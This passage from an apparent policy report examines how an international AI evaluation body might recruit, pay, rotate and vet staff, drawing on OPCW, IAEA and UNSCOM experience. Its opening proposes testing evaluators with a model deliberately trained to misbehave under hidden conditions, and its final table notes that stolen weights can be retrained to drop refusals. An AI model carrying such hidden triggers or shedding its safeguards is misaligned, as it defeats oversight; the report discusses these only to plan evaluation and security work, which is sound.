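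A practical test should be possible for AI evaluators. The examiners could train a model to misbehave under certain conditions, give it to the candidates and see who finds the fault. They would have to supervise the test closely, because AI tools may soon be able to do much of the work, and replace it often, because published faults are easy to learn.

### What a smaller pool costs

A simple model illustrates the rough size of these effects. Suppose that applicants' ability at a job follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the organisation can measure it perfectly and always hires the best applicant. Ability is expressed in standard deviations above or below the average applicant.

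The chance that all 142 applicants fall below a given level is the chance that one does, raised to the power of 142. It follows that the best applicant will, on average, score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top one in 200. If only a tenth of the applicants, 14 people, have an acceptable nationality, and nationality has nothing to do with ability, the best of them will average substantially lower, at about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top one in 22.

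Milder restrictions have a much smaller effect. Halving the pool from 142 to 71 lowers the expected best by only about 0.25. The drop is similar when selecting a group. The UN chose the 40 members of its AI panel from about 2,600 applicants. The best 40 of 2,600 would average about 2.5, and the best 40 of 1,300 would average about 2.3, a difference of 0.26.

The model can also be applied to the IAEA's late-stage preference. Suppose the panel recommends the best three of 142 candidates and the Director General chooses among them purely by nationality. If nationality is unrelated to ability, this amounts to picking one of the three at random, which lowers the expected ability of the person hired by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with always taking the best. Restricting the search to a tenth of applicants at the start lowers it by about 0.9. Leaving nationality to the end therefore sacrifices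 much less ability, provided that the shortlist is short and contains some of the nationalities the organisation wants.

Selection panels don't measure ability perfectly. If the correlation between their scores and actual ability is 0.5, every figure above shrinks by half. The top scorer of 142 applicants is then only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in actual ability, and the top scorer of 14 about 0.85. The nationality restriction therefore causes a smaller loss of ability, and a body that has to narrow its pool for political reasons can recover much of that loss with better tests. If it raised the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.77, a pool of 14 would produce someone as good as a pool of 142 does under the weaker test.

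Several of the assumptions are doubtful, and they don't all err in the same direction.

Many of the 142 applicants probably don't meet the minimum requirements. If only 20 do, a rule that excludes nine in ten leaves two people, and the best candidate's expected ability falls from about 1.9 to 0.6 standard deviations above the qualified group's average.

In some fields, the best few people outperform everyone else by more than a bell curve would predict. If this is true of finding hidden flaws in AI systems, failing to recruit the best person is a bigger loss than the model predicts.

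The model treats ability and nationality as unrelated. But experience with chemical weapons or large AI models is concentrated in a few countries, so a nationality restriction can exclude most of the strong candidates. A restriction can also improve the pool by making the organisation search in neglected countries. If the best people there have never heard of the organisation, the search may find better candidates than another round of applications from Vienna or Geneva.

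The model scores each person separately, but a team of inspectors needs a mix of skills, so the tenth-best chemist may add less than the best electrician. The studies of staff performance give more direct evidence on whether mixing nationalities itself helps or hurts a team's work.

### Where AI specialists come from and where they work

The concentration of AI expertise is the most serious of these problems for an AI body. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of people whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of these researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. The share working at Chinese institutions had been only 11% in 2019, so it has very likely grown further since 2022.

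American and Chinese institutions thus employed 70% of this group. In the hypothetical 300-post body from the last section, the UN's formula would give citizens of the two countries about a quarter of the posts. If the body kept strictly to that share, it would have to fill the other three quarters largely from the 30% of researchers who worked elsewhere. In the model, cutting the pool to 30%, or 43 applicants, lowers the expected best by about 0.4, which is a noticeable but not disastrous drop.

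Hiring for expertise probably conflicts less with national balance than the location of AI jobs suggests, because an organisation counts staff by citizenship, not by where they previously worked. A large share of the leading researchers in the United States grew up abroad. Many are still citizens of China, India or European countries, and would count towards those countries' shares if they joined an international body. They also tend to stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. A body that recruited only in San Francisco and London could therefore still hire a mix of nationalities. However, some governments might not accept such a staff as mixed. The Chinese government could reasonably doubt that a Chinese citizen with ten years at an American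 AI company adds a Chinese perspective, and the US government might have different doubts about the same person.

Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to who would be good at testing models. The work requires software engineers, security specialists and experts in fields such as biology. Many of them never publish at an AI conference, so the MacroPolo figures understate the pool of candidates for these jobs.

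Existing organisations have hardly begun to compete for these specialists. For 2026–2027, the OPCW's management proposed one new post for AI and data science, whose holder would also be responsible for knowledge management.

### Pay

The UN bases professional pay on that of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the US federal government's, and adds an allowance for the cost of living in each city. Pay depends on grade, location and family circumstances, so an AI specialist earns about as much as a lawyer of the same rank. UN rules allow an extra payment to attract experts in scarce fields, but only up to a quarter of base salary.

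The OPCW advertised its head of verification post at an estimated $15,952 a month, or about $191,000 a year. Inspectors and analysts earn considerably less, although staff of international organisations generally pay no national income tax on their salaries.

National AI institutes pay technical people somewhat better. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, advertised technical posts in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that scale is about what the OPCW pays a director, though the institute's figure is before tax. The institute can offer these salaries because the government gave it more freedom over pay than most of the civil service has.

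AI companies pay far more. In 2025, Anthropic commonly advertised research and engineering jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting company shares. The Wall Street Journal reported late that year that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times the OPCW director's salary. Shares can lose value, and the amounts vary widely between employees. Even so, a senior researcher who left such a company for an international body would probably give up most of their income.

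Whether this gap does more damage than nationality rules depends on whom it keeps away. A nationality rule removes people more or less regardless of how good they are, at least when many countries have specialists. Pay tends to remove the best, because they have the best alternatives. The selection model shows how much this matters:

| Who applies for the post | Expected ability of the best applicant |
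|---|---|
| 142 people from the whole field | 2.6 |
| Half of them, excluded by nationality | 2.4 |
| A tenth of them, 14 people | 1.7 |
| 142 people, but nobody from the top 1% of the field | 2.1 |
| 142 people, but nobody from the top 10% of the field | 1.2 |

Losing the top 1% of specialists to better-paid jobs does about twice as much harm as losing half of all applicants to a nationality rule. Losing the top 10% does more harm than excluding nine in ten applicants by nationality. More advertising wouldn't help much, because the extra applicants would still come from the lower 90%.

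The last two rows are exaggerated because they wrongly assume that every top specialist refuses and that companies pay people exactly according to the skills an evaluator needs. Some very capable people already work for governments, universities and non-profit groups at a fraction of what companies would pay them, because they care about the work or want to publish freely. Companies also pay for skills that an inspectorate has little use for, such as making training runs cheaper. If the people deterred by low pay were no better than the rest, low pay would only shrink the pool, as a nationality rule does. The real effect is probably between that and what the table shows, and closer to the table for the most senior technical posts.

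For AI specialists, pay is likely to limit expertise more than a moderate geographical preference would, but less than a strict national quota would in a field where few countries have any specialists. This could easily be different at the OPCW, because no industry pays munitions inspectors millions and their number depends mainly on which countries have trained them.

The two limits also affect each other. A UN salary would be a steep pay cut for an engineer at an American AI company, an ordinary move for a British civil servant and a large rise for a good university researcher in Nairobi or Dhaka. With a single pay scale, an AI body would probably attract many strong applicants from countries without large AI companies and few from the United States, and the American government might then complain that Americans were underrepresented. Raising pay only for testers would attract more Americans,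 but the testers would then earn more than colleagues of the same grade, most of whom would come from outside the United States.

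## Fixed terms, rehiring and staff lent by governments

Some international organisations limit the total time a person may work for them to a few years, however good that person is. These tenure limits regularly open up posts that can go to new nationalities, but they also remove specialists not long after they have become good at the job. The OPCW adopted a seven-year limit in 1999 and has been making exceptions to it since 2003.

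### What a tenure limit is for

The OPCW's limit covers nearly all professional staff, including inspectors. It exempts support staff, as well as translators and interpreters, whom the UN's desirable ranges also exempt. In one vacancy notice the OPCW offered a two-year first contract with six months' probation. The Director-General can stay slightly longer than the limit, because member states make the appointment for four years and may renew it once.

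A seven-year limit on service speeds up changes in the mix of nationalities. Suppose a region holds 10% of the posts and its nationals start to receive 20% of new appointments. Seven years later, the region will hold 20% of the posts if everyone leaves after seven years, but only about 13% if people stay for 25. Without a limit, the countries that supplied the first staff can keep their advantage for a generation.

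Governments also worry about entrenchment. An official who has run a section for twenty years knows far more about it than the ambassadors who are supposed to oversee it, most of whom will move to another posting within a few years. In *New Zealand Statement by H.E. Ambassador Susannah Gordon*, Gordon, New Zealand's ambassador to the OPCW, gave a more positive reason for limiting tenure, saying that a non-career body encourages people to carry skills back and forth between the OPCW, other organisations and member states.

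A tenure limit creates vacancies but doesn't determine who fills them. The OPCW (2010) told its members that the limit had "no impact whatsoever" on the criteria for appointments, which come from the paramount-consideration clause. The limit can also leave a small country unrepresented when its only official has to leave, unless another of its nationals wins a post.

### What seven years costs in experience

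If nobody left early, a seven-year limit would vacate one post in seven, or 14.3%, every year. OPCW members set average turnover at this rate in a decision (OPCW 2003). Resignations and retirements push the long-run rate higher, so 14.3% is a minimum.

The cost depends on how long people take to learn the job. If full proficiency takes 18 months and everyone stays for seven years, then 1.5 of every 7 years of staff time, about 21%, come from people who are still learning. The same calculation works for other lengths of service:

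| Average stay | Posts vacated each year | Staff time in the first 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 25% | 38% |
| 7 years | 14% | 21% |
| 10 years | 10% | 15% |
| 20 years | 5% | 8% |

If newcomers do half as much as experienced colleagues during their first 18 months, a body with a seven-year limit loses about 11% of its capacity, against 4% for one whose staff stay for twenty years. The difference is equivalent to about 21 people in a staff of 300. Many governments might accept that loss in exchange for a faster change in the nationalities of staff.

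Team leaders are harder to replace. If an inspector needs four years in the field before leading a team, a seven-year limit leaves only three years as a leader. Departures under a tenure limit are at least predictable, so the organisation can start looking for a successor months ahead.

Tenure limits do the most harm when many staff reach them together. The OPCW faced this problem early because it had hired much of its first staff at about the same time. In 2003 its members let the Director-General keep some of them beyond the seven-year limit to protect the organisation's finances and operations. By January 2009, no more than 10% of the staff subject to the limit who had been in post in July 1999 could remain, and the last of them had to leave by the end of 2009.

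In 2022 members of the OPCW expected 21 inspection team leaders to reach their term limit the following year, and *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) forecast a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. The pandemic had made the problem worse because there were few inspections between 2020 and 2022, so junior inspectors could not gain the experience they needed for promotion. *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) reports that 35 inspectors reached the limit in 2023, including the 21 team leaders.

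These figures show only how many staff left. Neither decision cites an inspection that went badly or took longer as a result, so the loss of quality is plausible but unmeasured.

### The OPCW's exceptions

Members first allowed the OPCW to rehire inspectors in December 2014. Under the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014), the Director-General could rehire a former inspector only if no other qualified candidate was available and the inspector had been gone for a full year. Rehired inspectors could stay for at most three years and make up no more than 20% of all inspectors. Members added that rehiring inspectors set no precedent for most other staff.

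They later relaxed some of these conditions. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017), the Executive Council's proposal for the first renewal, replaced the one-year gap with "a break in service" of no stated length and called rehiring a "critical requirement" for continuity. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) asked for more mentoring and cross-training by rehired inspectors and dropped the assurance about precedent. In 2024 members changed the 20% cap to apply to authorised inspector posts instead of inspectors employed. With 100 posts, 80 of them filled, this would raise the maximum number of rehires from 16 to 20.

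Other professionals got their first exception of this kind in November 2023. The OPCW (2023) allowed the Director-General to extend contracts past seven years for people with excellent records whose work needed continuity. General rehiring followed in March 2025. The three exceptions now work like this:

| | Former inspectors | Extensions for current staff | Other former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
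| Started | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Most at one time | 20% of inspector posts | 10 people | 20 people |
| Extra service | up to 3 years | 1 year at a time, up to 3 | 7 years, once only |
| Gap before returning | some break | none | normally 3 years |
| Main condition | no other qualified candidate | exceptional need for continuity | Director-General opens the post to former staff |
| Next review | 2026 | after three years | 2027 |

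The newest exception is in some ways the most generous. It lets former staff compete alongside everyone else, whereas the older rule lets a former inspector return only as a last resort. The OPCW can also waive the three-year gap when it urgently needs more candidates. Someone who returns under the new exception can serve 14 years in total, or in theory 17, because the decision doesn't exclude people who have already had a three-year extension.

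### The argument over rehiring

Rehiring inspectors caused little disagreement. Gordon and Panama's ambassador, Elizabeth Ward Neiman, led talks on tenure in 2023, and Gordon (2024) recalls in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Susannah Gordon* that members agreed the inspectors' arrangements were working well. Most delegations also supported modest changes for other staff.

Delegations could not agree on rehiring those other staff. According to Gordon and Ward Neiman's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), some feared that it would further disadvantage underrepresented regions. They also pointed out that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors. The Secretariat replied that without a general rule it would have to keep the separate rule for inspectors. After five meetings, the two ambassadors dropped rehiring and proposed only the extensions.

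New Zealand proposed targeted rehiring again a year later, with Mexico. Gordon (2024) argued that it could improve expertise as well as geographical and gender balance. She said the three-year gap before rehiring proved that the plan was not a "contract roll-over with a sabbatical". Mexico's ambassador, Carmen Moreno Toscano, said rehiring would bring back skilled people "from all regions" at no additional cost. The proposal covered six posts out of 470, or 1.3%, although her *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Mexico to the OPCW* put the share at less than 1%.

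The annual conference could not agree and passed the question to the Executive Council, which raised the cap from six people to 20, or 4.3% of the 470 posts. Twenty delegations spoke before the Council adopted the decision, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 108th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). At the same session, Uganda's ambassador, Mirjam Blaak Sow, spoke for China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They accepted that the tenure policy might change but insisted that the OPCW remain a non-career organisation (Blaak Sow, *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement*, 2025).

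The fear is that the two exceptions would leave fewer openings for underrepresented regions, and at the OPCW they could take away roughly one opening in eleven. If the OPCW filled both caps, people who had already served seven years would hold 30 posts. If newcomers held those posts instead, about four (30 ÷ 7) would fall vacant each year, compared with 46 recruitments in 2024. Rehired inspectors would reduce openings further.

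Former employees come from the countries that the OPCW hired from in the past, so rehiring them without regard to nationality tends to preserve the old distribution of nationalities. Gordon's argument works only if the Director-General uses the exception to bring back people from countries with few specialists. That could well happen in some cases, because if a country has only three chemical weapons experts, the best one may already have worked at the OPCW.

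Secretariats generally want longer terms. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) told its members that tenure limits left it "very vulnerable" to losing knowledge and competent staff, and made it less attractive than some other employers. IRENA's *Staff Tenure Policy* makes a reasonable case, but managers who write such papers have an interest in keeping their teams and perhaps their own jobs.

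### The IAEA's looser rotation

The IAEA also rotates its professional staff, who normally serve for up to seven years, but it has more freedom than the OPCW to keep people whose skills it needs. In 2023, the OPCW's Secretariat and several delegations used the IAEA as a model when they argued for flexibility.

Of its 1,136 regular professionals in June 2025, the IAEA expected 360 to leave within seven years, 277 because they would reach retirement age and 83 because they were already on a final contract. Under a strict seven-year limit, all 1,136 would leave in that time. If each person's last contract under that limit ran for two years, about 325 people would be on a final contract at any time, nearly four times the actual 83.

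The forecast counts only departures the Agency already knows about. In the two years to June 2025, 249 people left, or nearly 11% of the staff each year. At that rate, about 870 would leave over seven years. The IAEA therefore has fairly high turnover even with a loose limit, and its members have asked the Director General to use both retirements and rotation to hire from underrepresented states. A looser rule gives the Agency more say over which specialists it keeps, but governments have to trust it to choose fairly.

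Long service also creates shortages. The Agency expects 78 professionals to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, including 30 in the department that runs nuclear inspections. Two member states will lose at least half of their nationals on staff to retirement in the same period, and four others will lose between a quarter and a half.

### Staff whom governments pay for

An organisation can also borrow staff through secondment, in which a government or other employer lends an employee who normally expects to return. Either the international body or the lender pays the salary during the loan. The IAEA calls experienced specialists paid by the lender "cost-free experts".

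Governments also sponsor junior professional officers, early-career staff who spend a few years learning how an organisation works and meeting the managers who may later hire them. The IAEA's 16 sponsoring governments paid for 57 of these officers in the two years to June 2025, about one for every three regular professionals the Agency appointed.

The sixteen sponsors were Australia, Austria, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. All could afford the salaries. Some, such as France and Austria, already had many nationals at the Agency, but sponsored posts can also help a wealthy government with too few nationals there, such as Japan's, to correct the shortfall. Poorer governments with the same problem don't have that option.

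One remedy is for richer governments to pay for staff from other countries. The Netherlands already does this elsewhere in the UN system. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement and China asked the OPCW for a funded programme of internships and junior posts to give candidates from developing countries fair access to professional jobs. Such a programme could help these countries more than a tenure limit, because the vacancies a limit creates help only countries with qualified applicants.

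The IAEA's published table of staff by nationality includes only people in regular-budget posts who were hired through standard recruitment, so it leaves out everyone governments pay for. Member governments can find general information on junior officers and cost-free experts on a private website, but outside readers of the staffing report cannot tell how much work lent staff do or which governments lent them.

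The report covers consultants in more detail. The IAEA hires them for specific tasks with an end date, and had 280 in June 2025, up from 248 two years earlier. Of these, 43.6% came from developing countries, compared with 34.9% of regular professionals. Short contracts seem to make it easier to recruit from a wide range of countries, though a consultant usually has less influence than a section head. The IAEA also tightened its consultant contracts to prevent conflicts of interest, including ones that could give a consultant a commercial advantage.

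### Why organisations borrow people anyway

In March 2013 the UN received allegations of chemical attacks in Syria but had no chemical inspectors of its own. It borrowed nine from the OPCW and three experts from the World Health Organization, all volunteers and led by a Swedish scientist, as the OPCW's head at the time recalled in a speech (Uzumcu, 2024). Negotiations with the Syrian government delayed the team's arrival in Damascus until August. Days later, a much larger attack hit the suburb of Ghouta. The Secretary-General sent the team there first, and it reported in September that it had found clear evidence of the nerve agent sarin.

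The UN could not have recruited such a team in time through ordinary vacancies, and keeping twelve specialists on its payroll for an event that might never happen would have been wasteful. It borrowed them from international organisations whose employees were already bound to take no instructions from governments, so it got rare skills quickly without putting government employees on the team. Loans from governments offer the same speed and skills, but the people lent still have a government employer to consider.

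### Loans that a government can end

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union let its citizens work at the UN only on fixed-term secondments, after which they went home. This gave Moscow a say in whether they could stay longer. In a 1961 lecture at Oxford, Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, defended a largely permanent civil service, partly because officials who depend on their governments for their next job find it harder to be independent. The same objection applies, more weakly, to tenure limits, because an inspector who must leave after seven years may be thinking about a job in a home ministry by the fifth.

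Under the Soviet arrangement, a secondment could end an official's UN career even when the manager was satisfied with the work. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN as a translator and later worked on programme planning. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. His UN supervisor wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract lapse that December. The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice, asked to review the judgment, left it in place.

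In 1990 three Chinese language staff, Qiu, Zhou and Yao, won a similar case. The UN had refused to keep them without their government's consent, but the tribunal found that they had never been on a valid secondment. The two cases suggest that a body should write the terms of every loan into the contract at the start, including who may end it and whether the person may apply to stay.

### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

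After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. The OPCW did not exist yet. UNSCOM needed people who knew how such weapons worked, and governments lent it experts from their armed forces, weapons laboratories and intelligence services, and usually kept paying their salaries.

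The arrangement worked well technically. Inspectors were in Iraq within weeks, and UNSCOM later supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. In 1995 its biological specialists found from import records that Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Few people outside national weapons programmes would have understood the significance of those records. Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, which it had denied for four years.

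UNSCOM's connections to governments also caused trouble. Iraq hid material and documents, so UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to find them, with equipment and help from the United States and other governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used the operation to gather its own intelligence. The reports made Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spies at least partly credible. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

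How much of this was due to lent staff is debatable. In Truthdig's *Syria’s Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, a former UN inspector in Iraq blamed interference by the American and British governments and defended the inspectors as professional. He was defending his own colleagues, but he had a point, since a government that supplies listening equipment can misuse it no matter who pays the operators. Iraqi obstruction and divisions in the Security Council had also weakened UNSCOM. Still, lending staff made it difficult to show that an inspector from an intelligence service was working only for the UN.

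The Security Council changed the rules when it created a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999. Its inspectors became UN employees, subject to the ban on outside instructions, and the Council wanted them to come from the broadest possible geographical base. Their salaries came from Iraqi oil revenue. UNMOVIC trained a roster of people it could call up from their ordinary jobs, so it didn't need a large permanent inspectorate. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to supply any in return.

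UNMOVIC returned to Iraq in November 2002. By February there were more than 250 UN and IAEA staff in the country, from about 60 nations. Critics in Washington complained that the new inspectors had too little experience. In about four months, the inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned weapons programmes. The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles either. UNMOVIC's record shows that a more mixed inspectorate employed by the UN can do competent work. But UNMOVIC could draw on UNSCOM's archives and some of its former staff, and it was dealing with an Iraqi government under threat of invasion.

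### The UN's limits on free staff

UN member states had a similar argument about peacekeeping staff at headquarters. The number of peacekeepers grew quickly in the early 1990s, but member states did not pay for enough planners in New York. Governments filled the gap by lending more than a hundred military officers at their own expense. Most of the officers came from wealthier countries, and developing countries objected that these governments were buying influence over missions in which poorer countries supplied many of the soldiers.

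In 1997 the General Assembly restricted the UN's use of "gratis personnel", people whom governments provide free of charge. The Secretary-General could accept them only for very specialised work that existing staff could not do, or as urgent temporary help with a new or expanded task until the Assembly decided on funding. Most of the lent officers had left by early 1999.

The departure of the officers whom governments had lent for free made the department more representative but left it short of staff. In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found that 32 military officers at headquarters were planning for and guiding 27,000 troops in the field. Member states then agreed to pay for more posts, which they could have done before sending the lent officers home.

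## Security vetting and access to secrets

Military officers on loan to an international body usually bring a security clearance, a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. The body has no good substitute for a clearance when it hires people directly. Before clearing someone for its most sensitive secrets, a government searches police and intelligence files, looks into debts and foreign contacts, and often interviews former colleagues and neighbours. The IAEA and the OPCW have no police or intelligence service to do this. They can confirm a degree, call a former employer and ask for a police certificate, but the certificate comes from a government, usually the applicant's own.

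A national clearance process also assesses whether a person is loyal to their own government, while an international body needs someone who will keep its secrets from every outsider, including that government. A serving intelligence officer could therefore hold the country's highest clearance and still be a very poor recruit, as UNSCOM's experience in Iraq suggests.

Some organisations rely on employees' promises of secrecy and show each employee as little confidential information as possible. Others accept clearances that their member governments issue. The UN once let a government screen its own citizens for UN jobs.

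### Secrecy promises at the OPCW and the IAEA

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, every OPCW post has a formal description, set before hiring, that states how much confidential information its holder needs, if any. New employees sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the following five years (OPCW, 2015). The treaty also forbids disclosure after people leave and sets no end date, so the duty presumably outlasts the agreement.

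The OPCW gives member states at least 30 days' notice before it lets an employee see confidential information about activities on their territory. "Clearance" at the OPCW means internal permission to read certain files and doesn't require an investigation of the employee's private life. The OPCW may demand only the minimum information it needs to do its work, which also limits what employees could leak.

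The IAEA works in much the same way. Under its older safeguards rules, reprinted in IAEA (2026), staff may share confidential information only with the Director General and with colleagues he authorises because their safeguards duties require it. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement also lets a state ask inspectors to study especially sensitive plant designs on its premises, so the documents never go to Vienna.

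Host governments can add their own checks. In the United States, a nuclear company may show classified material to an IAEA representative only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has authorised disclosure to that person in writing, according to a rule published on FindLaw. Neither organisation's secrecy rules exclude anyone by nationality, but a government can deny a particular person access to its own secrets.

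The penalties for leaking secrets are severe on paper but may be hard to enforce. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Director-General to investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach, and to discipline staff who broke the rules. In serious cases he may waive the employee's immunity, the legal protection that normally stops national courts from trying international officials for their work. A national court would then have to take the case. A working group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which set up the organisation before the treaty took effect, discussed which courts could do so and whether several could claim the case at once. The choice of court matters because the employee's home country may have received the secret, in which case its prosecutors would have little reason to act.

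A company that loses a trade secret through an OPCW employee can't expect damages from the organisation, since the Convention says the OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches. States can take a dispute to a Confidentiality Commission of twenty people, four from each regional group. The commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025 (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

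### Leaks at both organisations

The most damaging known leak from the IAEA went to Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Iranian officials had obtained confidential Agency documents between 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare cover stories for the inspectors. The newspaper relied on Iranian records that Israel had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. In May 2025 the IAEA told its members it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. Nobody has shown publicly who supplied the documents.

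An inspectorate loses much of its advantage when the inspected state knows the questions beforehand. It's hard to say how much this leak hurt the IAEA's investigation, because Iran had many other ways to obstruct it. But more than twenty years after first asking about one Tehran site, Lavisan-Shian, the IAEA was still trying to establish what had happened there.

In the OPCW's best-known breach, the press obtained internal documents in 2019 about a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. One was an engineering assessment in which an OPCW employee argued that two gas cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This mattered because only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft there. In February 2020, investigators appointed by the Director-General concluded that two former officials had violated their secrecy obligations. Syria and Russia kept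 citing the documents as evidence that the OPCW had suppressed dissent, while the OPCW stood by its published findings.

Background checks would probably not have prevented the Douma leak because, as far as the public record shows, the two officials were motivated by disagreement with the OPCW's conclusions. A formal way to record dissent inside the organisation might have done more, although someone who believes a finding is false may not be satisfied with having their objection recorded.

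Vetting staff also does not protect an organization from spying by outsiders. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

These cases show that secrecy promises have failed to protect some of the IAEA's most sensitive files, and that the organisation could take many years to discover a leak. They are no guide to how often staff leak, since spies who are never caught leave no public record.

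### National clearances in NATO and the EU

NATO and the European Union (EU) require a national clearance for anyone who handles their more sensitive secrets. The EU's *Decision of the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (2023) defines EU classified information by the harm its disclosure could do to European interests. Vetting is more thorough for access to information whose disclosure could do more harm.

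When an EU official needs access to classified information, the institution asks the security authority of the official's home country to investigate. The authority looks for criminal convictions, links to spies or terrorists, lies on the application, addiction and serious debt. It also asks whether anyone could put pressure on the person through relatives. The investigation goes back at least ten years for top secret information and at least five for lower levels. The authority reports its conclusion, and the institution decides whether to grant access. Officials with top secret access need a new check every five years, and those with access to lower levels need one every ten. NATO has a similar system, and its members accept each other's clearances without repeating the investigation.

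An official whose government refuses a security clearance can't do a job that requires one. Home governments can therefore veto many of their citizens' careers, and they don't always have to explain why. EU and NATO members tolerate this because they are allies with broadly similar standards, and NATO hires only citizens of its member states.

Even among allies, weak security in one member state can expose secrets shared by all. In the early 2000s Herman Simm headed the Estonian authority that decided which Estonians could see NATO secrets, while also working for Russian intelligence. Estonia arrested him in 2008, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

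This risk grows with membership. Suppose a hostile service has a 1% chance each year of getting someone like Simm into any given country's vetting authority. Its chance of getting into at least one authority in a given year would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%, among NATO's 32 members, and 86% among 193 members. The 1% is invented and real risks vary a great deal between countries, but a worldwide body would have many more weak points than NATO.

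It would also lack the trust that makes the system work. The United States would not open its files to someone because Russia had cleared them, and Russia would not accept an American clearance either. The same is surely true of the United States and China, the two countries whose AI secrets matter most.

### The American loyalty programme

The longest-running case of home-government screening began early in the Cold War. From 1949 the US State Department secretly told the UN which American candidates and employees it believed to be Communists. In October 1952 a Senate subcommittee began to question American UN staff in public. Some refused to say whether they had belonged to the Communist Party, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, dismissed staff who had refused.

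In January 1953 President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which made the screening official. The procedure had several steps:

1. American employees and applicants filled in a questionnaire and gave their fingerprints.
2. The Civil Service Commission and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checked their records and, for many, interviewed people who knew them.
3. A loyalty board decided whether there was "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government. Evidence could include membership of organisations that the Attorney General considered subversive.
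4. The Secretary of State sent the conclusion to the Secretary-General.

The order also covered other UN agencies, such as the World Health Organization, and many jobs in which nobody would see a military secret.

The board formally only gave advice, but a Secretary-General could hardly ignore it, because the United States paid about a third of the UN's budget and hosted its headquarters. Lie let FBI agents fingerprint and question staff inside the building. His successor, Hammarskjöld, had them leave in November 1953.

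The programme was difficult to reconcile with Article 100 of the UN Charter. An American official who knew that the FBI might interview their neighbours had good reason to avoid views that Washington disliked. The test also measured loyalty to one member state, which is close to the opposite of what the Charter requires of UN staff. The American government could argue that it was only supplying information, and that the Charter itself requires integrity.

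Tribunals soon limited how the organisations could act on American advice. In 1953 the UN's staff tribunal ruled on 21 dismissals and found for the employee in 11. It held that a permanent employee who refused to testify had not committed serious misconduct. Members of the US Congress objected to paying the compensation, about $179,000 in total, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honour the awards. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, refused to renew the contracts of Americans who would not cooperate with the loyalty board, and it lost four such cases in 1955.

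The screening continued for three more decades, until American courts ended it. In 1984 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled for David Ozonoff, a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization, because the loyalty test penalised lawful beliefs and associations. In 1986 a federal court in Pennsylvania barred the government from enforcing the screening order.

This screening had little apparent security benefit. The best-known spy case at the early UN involved Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN's staff, whom the FBI arrested in 1949 while he was meeting an American source from the Justice Department. An American loyalty check would not have covered him. Soviet screening did not stop Arkady Shevchenko, one of the UN's most senior Soviet officials, from secretly working for the CIA before he defected in 1978.

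### The secrets an AI body would hold

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model, and can usually retrain it to answer requests that the developer taught it to refuse. An AI body would come across other secrets as well, and a leak of each would do a different kind of harm. From the most harmful to the least, a reasonable order is:

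| Secret | Main harm from a leak | How easily one person could take it | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the strongest models | Others run the model without safeguards | Hard, because the file is huge | Until equally strong models are widely available |
| Dangerous biological or cryptographic findings | Attackers act before defences exist | Easy, a few pages or a good memory | Until people have a treatment or safer systems, possibly years |
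| Training methods | Rival developers catch up faster | Easy for an expert | Months to a few years |
| Unreleased test results | Unfair trading in shares, and early warning to a developer that is evading the rules | Easy | Usually until the model's release |

Weights come first because a thief could use a strong model to produce many of the dangerous findings in the row below. The order could reverse for particular findings. A method for making a virus more contagious could do more harm than the theft of a mediocre model, and nobody can withdraw the method once it is public.

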